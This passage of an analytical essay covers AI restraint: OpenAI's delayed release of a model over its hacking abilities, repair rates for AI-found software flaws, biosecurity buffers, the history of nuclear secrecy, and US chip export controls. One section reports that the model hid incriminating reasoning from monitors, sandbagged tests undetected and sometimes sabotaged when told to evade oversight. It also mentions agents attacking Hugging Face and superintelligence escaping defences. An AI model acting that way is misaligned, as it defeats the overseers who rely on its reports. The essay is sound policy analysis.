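On 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in its Astra model. Under the company's safety rules, a model has critical abilities if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human guidance. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) says the company paused all internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) says this might be the first time a leading company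 had promised to slow one of its models over such concerns.

OpenAI had already stopped some training after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, for the newest models the company planned to release. The largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August. The precautions included monitoring, which the company estimated takes about 20% as much compute as running the model being monitored.

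On 1 September OpenAI confirmed the critical rating and said the new safeguards were good enough for release. Selected organizations got Astra on 3 September (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026). A day later the company began giving it to business customers and subscribers on its more expensive plans (Hall, *OpenAI releasing major upgrade to ChatGPT and Codex with GPT-6 Astra*, 2026). Forlini linked the company's caution to the Hugging Face attack (*OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features*, 2026). A small group of testers got the advanced security features first, and other defenders were to follow.

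The wider release came only four weeks after the announcement. Astra had no public release date before August, so outsiders can't tell how much withholding it delayed its release. OpenAI's announcements also don't state how many flaws Astra found or helped fix.

OpenAI used the time mainly to improve its own safeguards. In a test of attempts to trick the model into forbidden hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor. OpenAI credits new training techniques in *Path to Astra* (2026), but it is unclear how much of the improvement depended on the extra weeks. Altman did not want a long restriction. The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *OpenAI：因网络安全风险，延缓Astra模型发布* (2026), reported his view that keeping the best models in a few hands is a poor strategy, but that Astra needed a little more time.

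Withholding a finished model is easier for a company than halting development. In February Anthropic dropped a promise to pause training if its models became too powerful to control. It argued that the world could end up less safe if one company paused while others went ahead. Two months later it withheld Mythos Preview. The two decisions are compatible, because a company that delays a release loses sales but can keep training and stay ahead of its rivals. OpenAI's pause in training went further, since the pause also delayed work on later models.

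### How many flaws defenders fixed in time

The best figures on repairs cover open-source software, whose code anyone can read and which volunteers often maintain. Anthropic's models search the code, and Anthropic reports flaws privately to the maintainers, often after an outside security firm has checked them. By 22 May, Anthropic (2026) had reported 1,596 flaws and knew of 97 fixes. eWeek's *Anthropic Mythos Finds 23,019 Vulnerability Candidates as Patching Lags* (2026) noted that this was a small number of fixes compared with the number of confirmed flaws. By 2 November, Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 flaws and knew of 629 fixes. These totals include flaws found by Claude models other than Mythos.

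Maintainers fixed 532 flaws in 164 days, about 99 a month, while Anthropic reported around 650 new ones a month. The share of reported flaws still open fell from 94% to 88%, but their number nearly tripled, from 1,499 to 4,458.

Suppose an open-weight model as capable as Mythos Preview appeared on 2 November, near the end of the projected range. Attackers using it could then look for the 88% of reported flaws that were still open. If maintainers had already fixed F of N known flaws and fix r more each month, the share still open after another m months is

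1 − (F + rm) / N.

With F = 629, N = 5,087 and r = 99, two more months would lower the share from 88% to 84%. The table compares this with the results of faster repair. The last column shows the share if Anthropic also keeps reporting 650 new flaws a month.

| Repairs a month | Open on 2 November | Open two months later, no new reports | Open two months later, with new reports |
|---|---|---|---|
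| 99 (actual rate) | 88% | 84% | 87% |
| 500 | 88% | 68% | 74% |
| 1,000 | 88% | 48% | 59% |

At the actual rate of fixes, clearing the existing reports would take almost four years. Two extra months would clear about 4% of them at that rate, or about 40% if maintainers could fix 1,000 flaws a month. More help for maintainers would have done more than a slightly longer delay, and would also have made any delay more useful.

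Faster repair is possible. In three weeks companies used one of Anthropic's publicly available models to fix more than 2,100 flaws in their own code, over three times as many as open-source maintainers had fixed by November. Fixing your own code is quicker than reporting a flaw to a volunteer and waiting. Some open-source maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly because they needed time to design fixes. In August Anthropic set up a $35 million fund, paid in credits for using its models, to help secure open-source projects.

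The 88% figure could mislead in either direction. Security firms had confirmed about 4,000 more findings than Anthropic had passed on from their reviews. Some were duplicates or flaws that maintainers would not fix, but the true share of open flaws was probably higher than 88%. Anthropic also lowered some of its November totals after finding duplicate reports, according to its *About this dashboard* (2026), so the monthly rates are approximate. But maintainers seem to fix the worst flaws first. In May they had fixed 14% of the high- and critical-severity flaws and only 6% of all reported flaws.

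An attacker may also need only one open flaw. If a system has ten flaws, and each independently has a 90% chance of having been fixed, the chance that all ten are fixed is only 35%. If each has a 99% chance, the chance that all are fixed rises to 90%. On this model, the last few repairs protect the system far more than the first few, so a buffer that ends early could lose much of its value. Early repairs still help because every fix leaves attackers with fewer flaws to find.

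A fix also protects users only after they install it. Anthropic warns that its count covers released fixes, whether or not they are widely used. If half the affected users had installed each of the fixes available on 2 November, the average user would have been protected against only about 6% of the reported flaws. Software companies usually wait around 45 days after releasing a fix before publishing details of the flaw, to give users time to update. Some hospitals and factories run old equipment that they can't easily update, so a buffer of a few months may do almost nothing for them.

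### Biological weapons

Anthropic also restricted what Fable 5 could do in biology and chemistry because it worried that well-funded groups could use the model for dangerous research. It passed most requests on these subjects to the weaker model. Defenders would find extra time harder to use here than in cybersecurity. A model that finds a software flaw can often help write the fix, and millions of computers can download it within days, but protecting people from a new disease requires laboratories, factories, clinical trials and clinics.

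The Covid-19 vaccines show the difference. Britain authorized the first fully tested vaccine about eleven months after scientists published the virus's genome in January 2020. This was extraordinarily fast, but it still took most of another year for half the world's population to get a first dose. A buffer of 4 to 7 months would have ended before the first authorization. Defenders also wouldn't know before an attack which disease to make a vaccine against.

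Some defences work against many diseases. Companies that make DNA to order can check what their customers are asking for, governments can stockpile protective masks, and building owners can install better air filters. The checks on DNA orders could start within months because they involve relatively few companies, whereas fitting filters across a country would take years. Governments can begin all of this before any model becomes dangerous. If they wait until a developer announces a dangerous model, that model would probably have to stay restricted for years while they prepare.

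### When the first system is itself the danger

An adaptation buffer works only if the developer that first reaches a dangerous ability can hold it safely. If that developer reaches it today and attackers get it six months later, defenders have six months to prepare. But if the AI system itself is the threat, the danger begins today and there is no buffer. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were still in testing, and no malicious customer was directing them, so withholding them from the public could not have prevented the attack.

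OpenAI's safeguards for Astra therefore applied inside the company as well. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model was better than its predecessor at respecting security limits. It was also less likely to write incriminating information in its reasoning, which OpenAI's monitors read. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately perform badly on tests without being caught, and it sometimes got away with sabotage. OpenAI notes that these results come largely from tests with such instructions. They still show that a defence can weaken as the model it monitors becomes more capable.

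Superintelligence would make this problem much worse. Defenders can repair only the flaws they or their tools can find, and a system far more capable than those tools would probably find others. It might also not need software flaws if it could persuade people to help it or develop weapons nobody had prepared for. Better defences could still help against weaker systems and give people more warning. But the time before anyone builds superintelligence would matter most, because researchers could use it to work on alignment.

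Buterin accepts that defence may not be enough. In *d/acc: one year later*, published in January 2025, he proposed that governments prepare a way to cut the world's available compute by 90 to 99% for one or two years at a critical moment. He would use it only if milder measures, such as making people liable for the harm their AI does, seemed too weak. He expected the extra time to be valuable because people work much harder on a problem once they see it as an emergency.

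## Nuclear secrecy and non-proliferation, which delayed the bomb's spread without stopping it

Nobody knows yet how attempts to restrain AI will end, but historians can say how attempts to restrain nuclear weapons, which began in 1939, turned out. Physicists first tried to keep the science of the bomb secret, and governments later tried to stop the weapon from spreading. Neither effort fully succeeded, as the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949 and nine countries have nuclear weapons today. Restraint eventually failed, as the futility argument predicts, and the open question is whether it still made a difference.

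### Szilard's first attempt

The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard thought of a nuclear chain reaction in 1933, soon after he fled to Britain from the Nazis. If a neutron striking an atom released two more neutrons, those could strike two more atoms, and so on, releasing an enormous amount of energy. *Scientists with a secret*, a 1976 history by Weart, describes how Szilard patented the idea and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. In 1935 he proposed that physicists share dangerous results only with colleagues in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries. Leading British physicists disliked secrecy and thought his chain reaction unworkable, which was true of the mechanisms he was then considering.

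Scientists in Germany discovered fission, the splitting of uranium atoms, in December 1938. Szilard asked Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University in New York, to keep research on it secret. Fermi answered "Nuts!" By March 1939 physicists at Columbia and in Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris had each found that fission releases neutrons. The Columbia group sent its papers to the Physical Review on 16 March, the day after Hitler's troops marched into what was left of Czechoslovakia. A few days later Szilard and Edward Teller outvoted Fermi, who then asked the journal to hold the papers back.

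Their plan let scientists keep credit for work they did not publish. Journals would record when each paper arrived but delay printing it, while laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark exchanged manuscripts privately. Two leading British physicists supported the plan, and a group in Washington agreed to join. Others at Columbia called it futile. Victor Weisskopf, who signed the telegram inviting the French, later recalled, "We knew this was a hopeless thing but we thought we had to try".

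Joliot refused in early April. His group doubted that everyone would keep to an agreement promoted by a couple of refugees, and feared losing credit and funding to rivals who published first. The French also expected private copies to reach Germany anyway, and a mistaken press report had led them to think that Americans had already published. The Columbia group then went ahead with its own papers, ending the restraint after about three weeks. Joliot was like a player in Grace's arms-race game, who should hold back only if he trusts the others to do the same. Weart thinks the French might have found the plan more plausible if Fermi or another leading scientist in America had written to them.

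On 22 April Joliot's group published an estimate that each fission releases three to four neutrons, easily enough for a chain reaction. Scientists in Britain and Germany then alerted their governments, which began to support research. Katja Grace studied the episode for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and concluded, according to MIRI's *New report* (2015), that Joliot's publication caused several powers to start nuclear weapons programmes. If so, silence would have delayed them, though perhaps only by months, because the idea was already spreading through the press. Literary Hub's *Inside the International Race to Invent the Atomic Bomb* quotes a New York Times headline from that spring saying that a bit of uranium could wreck New York.

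### The censorship of 1940

Szilard's second attempt at secrecy went better. Scientists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission when war broke out in September 1939, but Americans carried on. In February 1940 Szilard held back his own paper, in which he calculated that a nuclear reactor would probably work. In May he persuaded Louis Turner of Princeton to withhold a paper in which Turner predicted that a reactor would turn ordinary uranium into a new element that could also undergo fission. The element was plutonium, and Turner had unknowingly described the easiest route to a bomb.

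In June two scientists at Berkeley published the first step of the same process because they had not seen its connection with fission. Physicists as far away as Britain protested. Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, wrote to the editors of scientific journals proposing that a committee read every paper on fission before publication. The editors agreed, and within weeks Breit's committee controlled what American scientists published on the subject. The government was not involved, and the United States did not enter the war until almost a year and a half later.

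The most disputed secret was a measurement of how strongly carbon absorbs neutrons. A reactor that runs on natural uranium needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them. Graphite, a form of carbon, was the cheapest candidate, but nobody knew how much it absorbed. Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the American government's official account of 1945, reports that Fermi, Szilard and Herbert Anderson improved the measurement at Columbia in the spring of 1940. They got 3.0 millibarns, a unit for how likely an atom is to capture a neutron, which was low enough for a reactor. Szilard wanted to keep the figure secret, and Fermi lost his temper. George Pegram, the head of the group, eventually took Szilard's side.

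### Why Germany gave up on graphite

In January 1941 Walther Bothe and Peter Jensen made the same measurement in Heidelberg, using the purest graphite that Siemens produced in bulk. They concluded that carbon itself had a neutron absorption of 7.5 millibarns, with an uncertainty of 1 millibarn either way. A colleague had calculated that a reactor could work only if the figure was below 7.8. Bothe decided that carbon was unsuitable without enriched uranium, and the Germans concentrated on heavy water, a rare form of water made with a heavier kind of hydrogen.

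Heavy water is an excellent moderator but was hard to get. At the start of the war one Norwegian plant was producing about 20 litres a year. The Germans expanded the plant, but Norwegian commandos and Allied bombers attacked it, and the Germans never had enough heavy water. Their last reactor experiment, in early 1945, failed to sustain a chain reaction, which Fermi's graphite reactor in Chicago had achieved in December 1942.

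Weart argues that the war might have gone differently if Columbia had published its figure, because the Germans would have known that graphite could work. Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024), in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*, re-examined the German reports and disagree. They think Bothe was largely right about the graphite he had, though wrong about carbon.

Bothe's sample contained about seven boron atoms for every million carbon atoms. Boron absorbs neutrons more than 200,000 times as strongly as carbon, so even this trace mattered. To allow for impurities, Bothe burned some of the graphite, measured the absorption of the ash, and subtracted it from the total. But most of the boron escaped as vapour during the burning, so he blamed its absorption on the carbon. Fermi had burned a sample of American graphite about two weeks earlier and was equally puzzled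 to find so little boron in the ash. Physicists on both sides also relied on an earlier measurement of how strongly carbon scatters neutrons, which was about a fifth too low. Park and colleagues corrected the wartime results with modern data:

| Material | Absorption, in millibarns | Impurities, as parts per million of boron |
|---|---|---|
| Siemens graphite, tested by Bothe | 7.7 | 6.6 |
| Ordinary American graphite (AGX) | 5.5 | 3.4 |
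| American graphite from purer coke (Speer) | 4.5 | 1.9 |
| American nuclear-grade graphite (AGOT) | 4.1 | 1.4 |
| Pure carbon | 3.2 | 0 |

The Siemens graphite falls just under the limit of 7.8, but a reactor built from it would have been impractically large. The Americans solved the problem mainly by finding a better raw material, an unusually pure petroleum coke in Pennsylvania that they learned of in the winter of 1941–42. The government gave their graphite order the highest wartime priority. Germany had stopped receiving American petroleum coke in January 1940 and was severely short of coke for making steel.

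The German reports also suggest that Germany needed more than the missing Columbia figure to use graphite. Wilhelm Hanle, a physicist in Göttingen, pointed out in April 1941 that boron might explain Bothe's result. An army review in February 1942 accepted that the sample contained boron, but rejected carbon anyway because the reviewers thought purer material was practically impossible to make. Columbia's figure could have led the Germans to look for impurities perhaps a year earlier, but they would still have needed a supply of sufficiently pure coke.

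However, in 1947 a former director of the Siemens factory told Werner Heisenberg, a leading physicist in the German project, that the company could have supplied purer graphite for scientific work at any time. Park and colleagues suspect that he meant a hotter furnace treatment, which removes other impurities but not boron. If they are right, Weart's claim is too strong, though because of Columbia's secrecy, Germany still lacked a good reason to keep looking.

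### Germany's decision in 1942

Graphite was only part of the reason Germany had no bomb. By the end of 1941 the German army faced a long war against the Soviet Union and the United States, and it would support uranium research only if the work was certain to be useful in the foreseeable future. After a review in February 1942, the army handed the work to the civilian Ministry of Education.

Historians mostly explain Germany's failure to pursue a bomb as a judgement about time and money. Physics Today's *The elusive truth of Farm Hall* summarizes historian Mark Walker's view that Germany had no equivalent of the Manhattan Project, America's wartime bomb programme, because officials and scientists believed that nobody could build a bomb in time to use it. Gottstein argues that the Germans gave up on the bomb because it would have been extremely expensive, slow to build and useless for winning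 the war. He rejects the theory that Heisenberg sabotaged the project for moral reasons. Grace concludes that Szilard's secrecy efforts probably slowed the German project in expectation, but that this may not have mattered much because Germany fell far behind for unrelated reasons.

These explanations overlap a little. The army thought a bomb was far away partly because its scientists had no working reactor to show. If Columbia had published its finding that graphite worked, the project would at least have looked more promising before the review. Even so, a country so short of coke, steel and time seems unlikely to have built the factories that a bomb required.

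Szilard could not have known any of this in 1940. Germany had discovered fission, had excellent physicists and was conquering much of Europe, so it was well worth publishing some papers late for a small chance of delaying a German bomb. People deciding on restraint in AI must likewise act before they know how close their rivals are.

### What secrecy gave away

Halting publication can itself reveal a secret. The Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed during the war that American journals had stopped carrying new papers on nuclear physics. According to The New York Review of Books, he correctly concluded that the Americans had a secret project, and in April 1942 he wrote to Stalin urging that the Soviet Union start its own. Breit's committee had let some harmless papers through, but evidently not enough to hide the gap. TIME also reported the censorship, noting that the Physical Review had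 shrunk from two issues a month to one.

Flerov's letter may have had little effect. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Georgy Flerov* says it is unclear whether Stalin ever saw it. Soviet spies had better information. Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995) reports that an agent in London confirmed in September 1941 that Britain had decided to build a bomb. *David Holloway. Stalin and the Bomb*, a review of Holloway's 1994 history, credits the secret police chief Lavrenty Beria with first drawing Stalin's attention to the Allied plans in early 1942.

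Open publication had helped the Soviet Union too. Maslov (1941), in *Letter from V.A. Maslov to the People's Commissar of Defence of USSR*, cited many recent research papers when he called for military work on atomic energy, although leading scientists in Moscow doubted the idea. Secrecy could stop the publication of such research, but it could not stop spies such as Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the American bomb laboratory in Los Alamos, who gave the Soviet Union a sketch of the bomb and the method of detonating it.

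Stalin restarted nuclear research in September 1942, but Physics Today's *History of the Soviet atomic industry* notes that he made it a high-priority industrial project only after the Americans bombed Hiroshima in August 1945. The explosion showed every government that a bomb was possible, a fact censorship could not hide. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb four years later. According to Houghton, American experts had thought 1953 the earliest likely date, so the American lead lasted about half as long as they had expected.

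Those four years went largely into finding uranium and building reactors and factories, which no spy could provide. Stolen information could also mislead. Holloway, in *New Light on Early Soviet Bomb Secrets*, reports that Fuchs passed on early American hydrogen bomb ideas that turned out not to work. Soviet scientists tried until early 1954 to build a practical bomb from one of them.

### Kennedy's forecast and the treaty of 1968

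After the war the question changed from who would build the first bomb to how many countries would have one. By 1963 four countries did: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and France. In *The President's News Conference*, Kennedy (1963) said he was haunted by the feeling that there might be 10 nuclear powers by 1970 and 15 or 20 by 1975, and he imagined a president in the 1970s facing as many as 25.

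About seven countries actually had nuclear weapons in 1975, counting India, which had tested a device the year before, and Israel, which has never confirmed its weapons. South Africa later built six bombs and dismantled them around 1990. North Korea became the tenth country to build nuclear weapons when it tested one in 2006. Kennedy had feared there would be a tenth by 1970. Nine countries have nuclear weapons today, since South Africa gave its up.

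Kennedy made his forecast while arguing for a ban on nuclear tests, and it described what might happen "unless we are successful". Later that year the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to ban all tests except those underground. The forecast could also have been too gloomy from the start, since many countries that could have built a bomb never seriously wanted one. The gap between 25 and nine therefore does not measure what restraint achieved.

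The main legal restraint is the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which countries began to sign in 1968 and took effect in 1970. It recognizes five nuclear powers, the four that had the bomb in 1963 plus China. All other members promise never to acquire nuclear weapons and to let inspectors check their civilian nuclear sites. In return, they may use nuclear technology for peaceful purposes, and the five promise to negotiate towards disarmament. Disarmament has gone badly. Glaser (2025), in *How Scientists and Engineers Can Help Shape Technologies*, notes that the number of nuclear weapons in the world is rising for the first time since the Cold War.

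About 190 countries have joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. India, Pakistan and Israel never did, and all three have the bomb. North Korea joined in 1985, cheated, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a weapon in 2006. It is the only country to have joined the treaty and then built a bomb. Iraq and Libya also ran secret weapons programmes while they were members. Inspectors did not discover Iraq's until after the 1991 Gulf War, and Libya gave its programme up in 2003.

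Only one of the Non-Proliferation Treaty's roughly 185 non-nuclear members has built a bomb, partly because countries that wanted one had good reason not to join. Much of the restraint also came from the United States, which protected allies such as West Germany and Japan, reducing their need for weapons of their own, and pressed South Korea and Taiwan to stop secret work. In 2016 the political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to correct for the fact that countries already willing to forgo the bomb tend to join, and still found that membership made a country less likely to pursue one. Sceptics can reply that no statistical method fully separates the treaty's effect from the wishes of those who signed it.

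Even a modest effect would have been valuable. If there would now be 15 to 25 nuclear powers without any restraint, and the treaty accounts for a quarter of the difference from today's nine, then it has kept between one and four countries from getting the bomb. The number of possible nuclear conflicts grows faster than the number of nuclear powers, since nine form 36 pairs and 20 would form 190. Although the treaty has failed several times, the world is probably safer than it would have been without it.

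### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Someone has to decide to use a bomb, so countries can deter a rival from using one by threatening to retaliate, as they have since 1949. A superintelligence with the wrong goals could act without anyone's decision, and threats might not deter it. Non-proliferation could survive North Korea's getting the bomb, but the first failure of a ban on superintelligence might leave no chance to recover. Restraint on AI is therefore better judged by how long it delays the first dangerous system. Limiting the number of owners to nine, as with nuclear weapons, would help little if one system was enough to cause a catastrophe.

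The 1968 treaty also required less of the strongest countries than a halt on AI would. It let five of them keep their weapons, and the United States and the Soviet Union both wanted to prevent others from catching up. A halt on AI would require the leading countries to stop their own work. They would also be much more tempted to leave the agreement, because the most capable AI models bring in billions of dollars, while bombs earn no money. That temptation would be weaker for a government that accepted Grace's argument that dangerous AI threatens its own builders.

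Uranium is easier to inspect than AI chips. Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, the isotope needed for a uranium bomb. Most power stations use fuel with 3 to 5%, while weapons usually need about 90%, so inspectors can measure whether a plant is enriching uranium beyond the level needed for fuel. Enrichment also takes large, specialized plants that are costly and hard to hide, although modern centrifuges need far less electricity than the first American plants did. The same AI chips can train a medical model or a dangerous one, so the draft AI treaty has to limit the size of training runs.

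Theft is also more serious with AI. In the 1970s the engineer A. Q. Khan took centrifuge designs from the Netherlands to Pakistan, but Pakistan still needed years to build the centrifuges and enrich enough uranium for a weapon. Someone who steals the weights of a trained model has the finished product, can copy it without limit, and needs only enough chips to run it.

Secrecy would probably hide less today than it did in 1940. Flerov's discovery mattered because the existence of an American project was a secret, whereas every government now knows that companies are racing to build advanced AI. Companies can still keep their methods secret, and a rival might waste months on an approach that another company already knows doesn't work. But Fuchs needed to pass on only a sketch and some descriptions, and an engineer who changes jobs can remember a good algorithm.

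Control over materials has lasted much longer than control over ideas. Joliot's refusal ended the first secrecy plan in weeks, and Fuchs defeated a much stricter one within a few years. But the difficulty of getting enriched uranium or plutonium still holds back countries that know roughly how a bomb works. The nearest equivalent for AI is the supply of advanced chips, which the United States already restricts. Restricting chips is less effective than restricting uranium, because physics sets a minimum amount of material for a bomb, while the number of chips needed to reach a given level of AI keeps falling.

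## Chip export controls and who reaches advanced AI first

Since October 2022, the United States has restricted the sale of advanced AI chips to China. The controls restrain only one side, because American companies can still buy as many chips as they can afford. Few people expect the controls to last forever. Traders smuggle chips, Chinese companies rent them abroad, and China is developing its own. Even imperfect controls can affect who reaches a dangerous ability first, and by how many months, although the futility argument implies that they are pointless.

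### Four years of rules and reversals

The Biden administration first required licences for certain advanced chips bound for China, as ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026) reports. In November 2023 it extended the requirement to Chinese-owned companies anywhere, so a Chinese firm's subsidiary in Singapore needed a licence too. In January 2025 it added limits for most other countries. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the January limits, though Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* notes that the 2023 rule stayed in force.

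Trump's policy towards China changed direction several times. In April 2025 his administration blocked the H20, a chip that Nvidia designed to comply with the earlier rules. CSIS's *Winning the Tech Race with China Requires More than Restrictions* said that such steps "might buy time" but were not a grand strategy. The administration later let Nvidia resume sales. According to SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said this was necessary to get China to restart its exports of crucial industrial materials.

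In December 2025 Trump went further and offered to allow sales of the H200, a much stronger chip, to approved Chinese customers in return for 25% of the proceeds. The next month, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) introduced case-by-case review of such exports, replacing a presumption that officials would refuse them. The think tank IFP had estimated that with chips of this generation, Chinese companies could build training clusters as capable as American ones for about 50% more.

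The latest rule tightened the controls again by counting remote access to large numbers of Nvidia's best chips as an export. It took effect on 19 November 2026, while Trump was preparing for talks with Xi Jinping. Chinese companies that could not legally buy the chips had still been able to rent time on them in other countries, as TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* describes. Providers have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence or cut off their Chinese customers, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026).

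### How much gets through

Nobody has an exact count of the smuggled chips. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), in *No Red Flags*, estimate the total at more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips, measured by the electricity they use. They work for SemiAnalysis, a firm that sells data on the chip industry. Part of their evidence comes from public trade statistics, in which China reports importing 75 times as much server equipment from Taiwan, by value, as Taiwan reports exporting to China.

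That ratio exaggerates the problem. Taiwan records where it ships a server, while China records where the server was made, so a machine that travels through Malaysia appears only in China's figures. Many of these servers are also ordinary ones that anyone may sell. The prices are stronger evidence, because servers that reach China through Malaysia and Indonesia cost $350,000 to $450,000 each on average, far too much for ordinary equipment. Nanos and colleagues conclude that at least $11 billion worth of AI hardware took such routes in 2026. They believe even more comes through the United States.

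Renting is even harder to measure. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that Chinese companies could be renting the equivalent of 670,000 to 9 million H100s. The range is wide because cloud companies don't publish the figure and the government apparently doesn't collect it.

The November rule already seems to have had some effect. SemiAnalysis counts $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that companies have delayed or cancelled since then. Nanos and colleagues also cite a Korean report that Nvidia told its manufacturers to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries. But they point out that a Chinese company could legally build a data centre inside the United States and use it from abroad. On 3 December a Senate committee questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about smuggling. EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers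 Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) reports that lawmakers are also examining whether officials mishandled an investigation into chips diverted through Singapore.

### How far behind China is

China's own chips can't yet make up for the foreign chips that export controls keep it from buying. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026), published by Epoch AI, examines one of China's largest AI data centres, which the chip designer Huawei runs in Inner Mongolia. Cottier and Bye measured the cooling equipment in satellite images, worked out how much power the buildings could use, and combined this with estimates of Huawei's chip sales. They estimated that the site has about 113,000 Huawei chips, with the computing power of 81,000 Nvidia H100s.

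Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that the Horinger site in China has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. The estimate is considerably uncertain, with a range of 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents, or roughly 3 to 12% of Colossus 2. Epoch AI projects that Horinger will reach 141,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028. It found only two other Chinese sites that probably match or slightly exceed Horinger.

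A comparison of two sites leaves out the chips China has elsewhere, including smuggled ones. If SemiAnalysis is right, the smuggled chips use almost nine times as much power as the chips at Horinger, and Nvidia's chips do more computation per watt. National estimates are therefore less lopsided. The writer Dan Wang, in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, estimates that the United States has seven times as much AI compute as China, a little below Parrack's ninefold estimate.

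The gap in production is much larger. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, estimate that Huawei will produce about a twenty-fifth as much compute as Nvidia. Huawei is limited by a shortage of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage in usable memory to shrink from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028, but by then it also expects Nvidia to get nine times as much computing power as Huawei from each gigabyte. Multiplying the two 2028 figures puts Huawei's output at about 1% of Nvidia's that year.

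Chinese models are much closer to American ones than these figures suggest. Wang puts them six to nine months behind, and Amodei put them 6 to 12 months behind. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported in late November that the gap could reach nine months. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) attributes the small gap partly to distillation, in which a company trains its model on the answers of a stronger one.

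The Chinese company DeepSeek has tried using Huawei's chips, with limited success. SemiAnalysis reported that the chips delayed the training of one of its models, and that Western hardware still produced most of its output. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as unstable and poorly documented, and predicts that Chinese developers will prefer Western chips for training for at least the next few years.

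### Why cheaper AI need not change the order

People who think restraint will fail mainly point to falling costs. But Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, show that falling costs have two effects. Training a program to classify a standard set of images with 93% accuracy cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 by 2021. The "access effect" is that many more people could afford to train such a program. The "performance effect" is that anyone who still had $1,000 to spend could train a better one. Tucker and colleagues described the same two effects for training with less data in *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (2020).

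The futility argument relies on the access effect and usually leaves out the performance effect. Suppose developer A has 10 units of compute and developer B has 1. Suppose also that better methods triple the usefulness of each unit every year, and that both developers learn of them at the same time. The table shows when each can train systems that would need 100, 1,000 and 10,000 units with today's methods.

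| Compute needed with today's methods | A gets there after | B gets there after |
|---|---|---|
| 100 units | 2.1 years | 4.2 years |
| 1,000 units | 4.2 years | 6.3 years |
| 10,000 units | 6.3 years | 8.4 years |

By the time B can train the first system, its cost has fallen a hundredfold, and A can already train the second. B reaches everything in the end, but always 2.1 years after A. If A has r times B's compute and the compute needed falls by a factor of g each year, B's delay is

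ln(r) / ln(g) years.

In reality, the largest developers also buy more compute every year. The earlier figures of fivefold yearly growth in training runs and a 2.7-fold improvement in methods make g 13.5. If B's spending grows as fast as A's, a tenfold compute advantage gives A a lead of only about 11 months, and the ninefold national advantage gives 10 months. Parrack thinks a leading American company has about 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart, which gives just under 6 months. These results are close to the measured gap, though partly by luck, since the formula leaves out distillation, theft and secret methods.

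By the same formula, smuggling that doubled China's compute would cut the American lead by about three months. That would be a serious loss from a lead of six to nine months, but it would not eliminate the lead.

Pilz and colleagues list several ways the order could change or the gap could close. A small developer catches up if the leaders run out of room to improve, as they did with programs that read handwritten digits. It also catches up if somebody steals the leader's model or the leader publishes it. The gap can also widen, for example if the leader's spending grows faster or the leader keeps some methods to itself.

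### Spending a lead on caution

A lead improves safety only if the developer delays its launch and uses the time for work such as testing its existing models, protecting them from thieves and making progress on alignment. In the earlier invented example, the risk of catastrophe starts at 30% and falls by two percentage points a year. A leader that waits for all of an eight-month lead reduces the risk to 28.7%, and with a two-year lead it could reach 26%. A leader that launches as soon as it can faces a 30% risk, however far behind its rival is.

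Parrack describes how a company could use an advantage in compute without stopping. With 3.5 times its rival's compute, it could devote twice the rival's total to capabilities research and still have 43% of its own left for safety, security and customers. He estimates that at equal capability, 3.5 times the compute makes research only about 1.9 times as fast because extra experiments bring diminishing returns, so the company would lose proportionally less speed than compute. He also doubts that racing saves much time. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release had delayed OpenAI by weeks to months by October 2026.

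A lead in AI can make caution easier. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in "The Free World Must Prevail", a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, that a tight race is the most dangerous situation because each side abandons caution for fear of the other. Anthropic says that governments in a close race may also be reluctant to regulate.

But after four years of controls, there is little sign that a lead over China makes American companies careful. Their closest competitors are each other. If the best American company is two months ahead of the second-best and nine months ahead of China, it can delay by only two months on its own before another American company catches up. To use the other seven months, all the leading American companies would have to slow down together, an idea President Trump rejected in September. A leader may also keep racing after its rival drops out,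 as the Americans did when they kept building the atomic bomb after Germany's defeat.

### When caution lets a careless rival win

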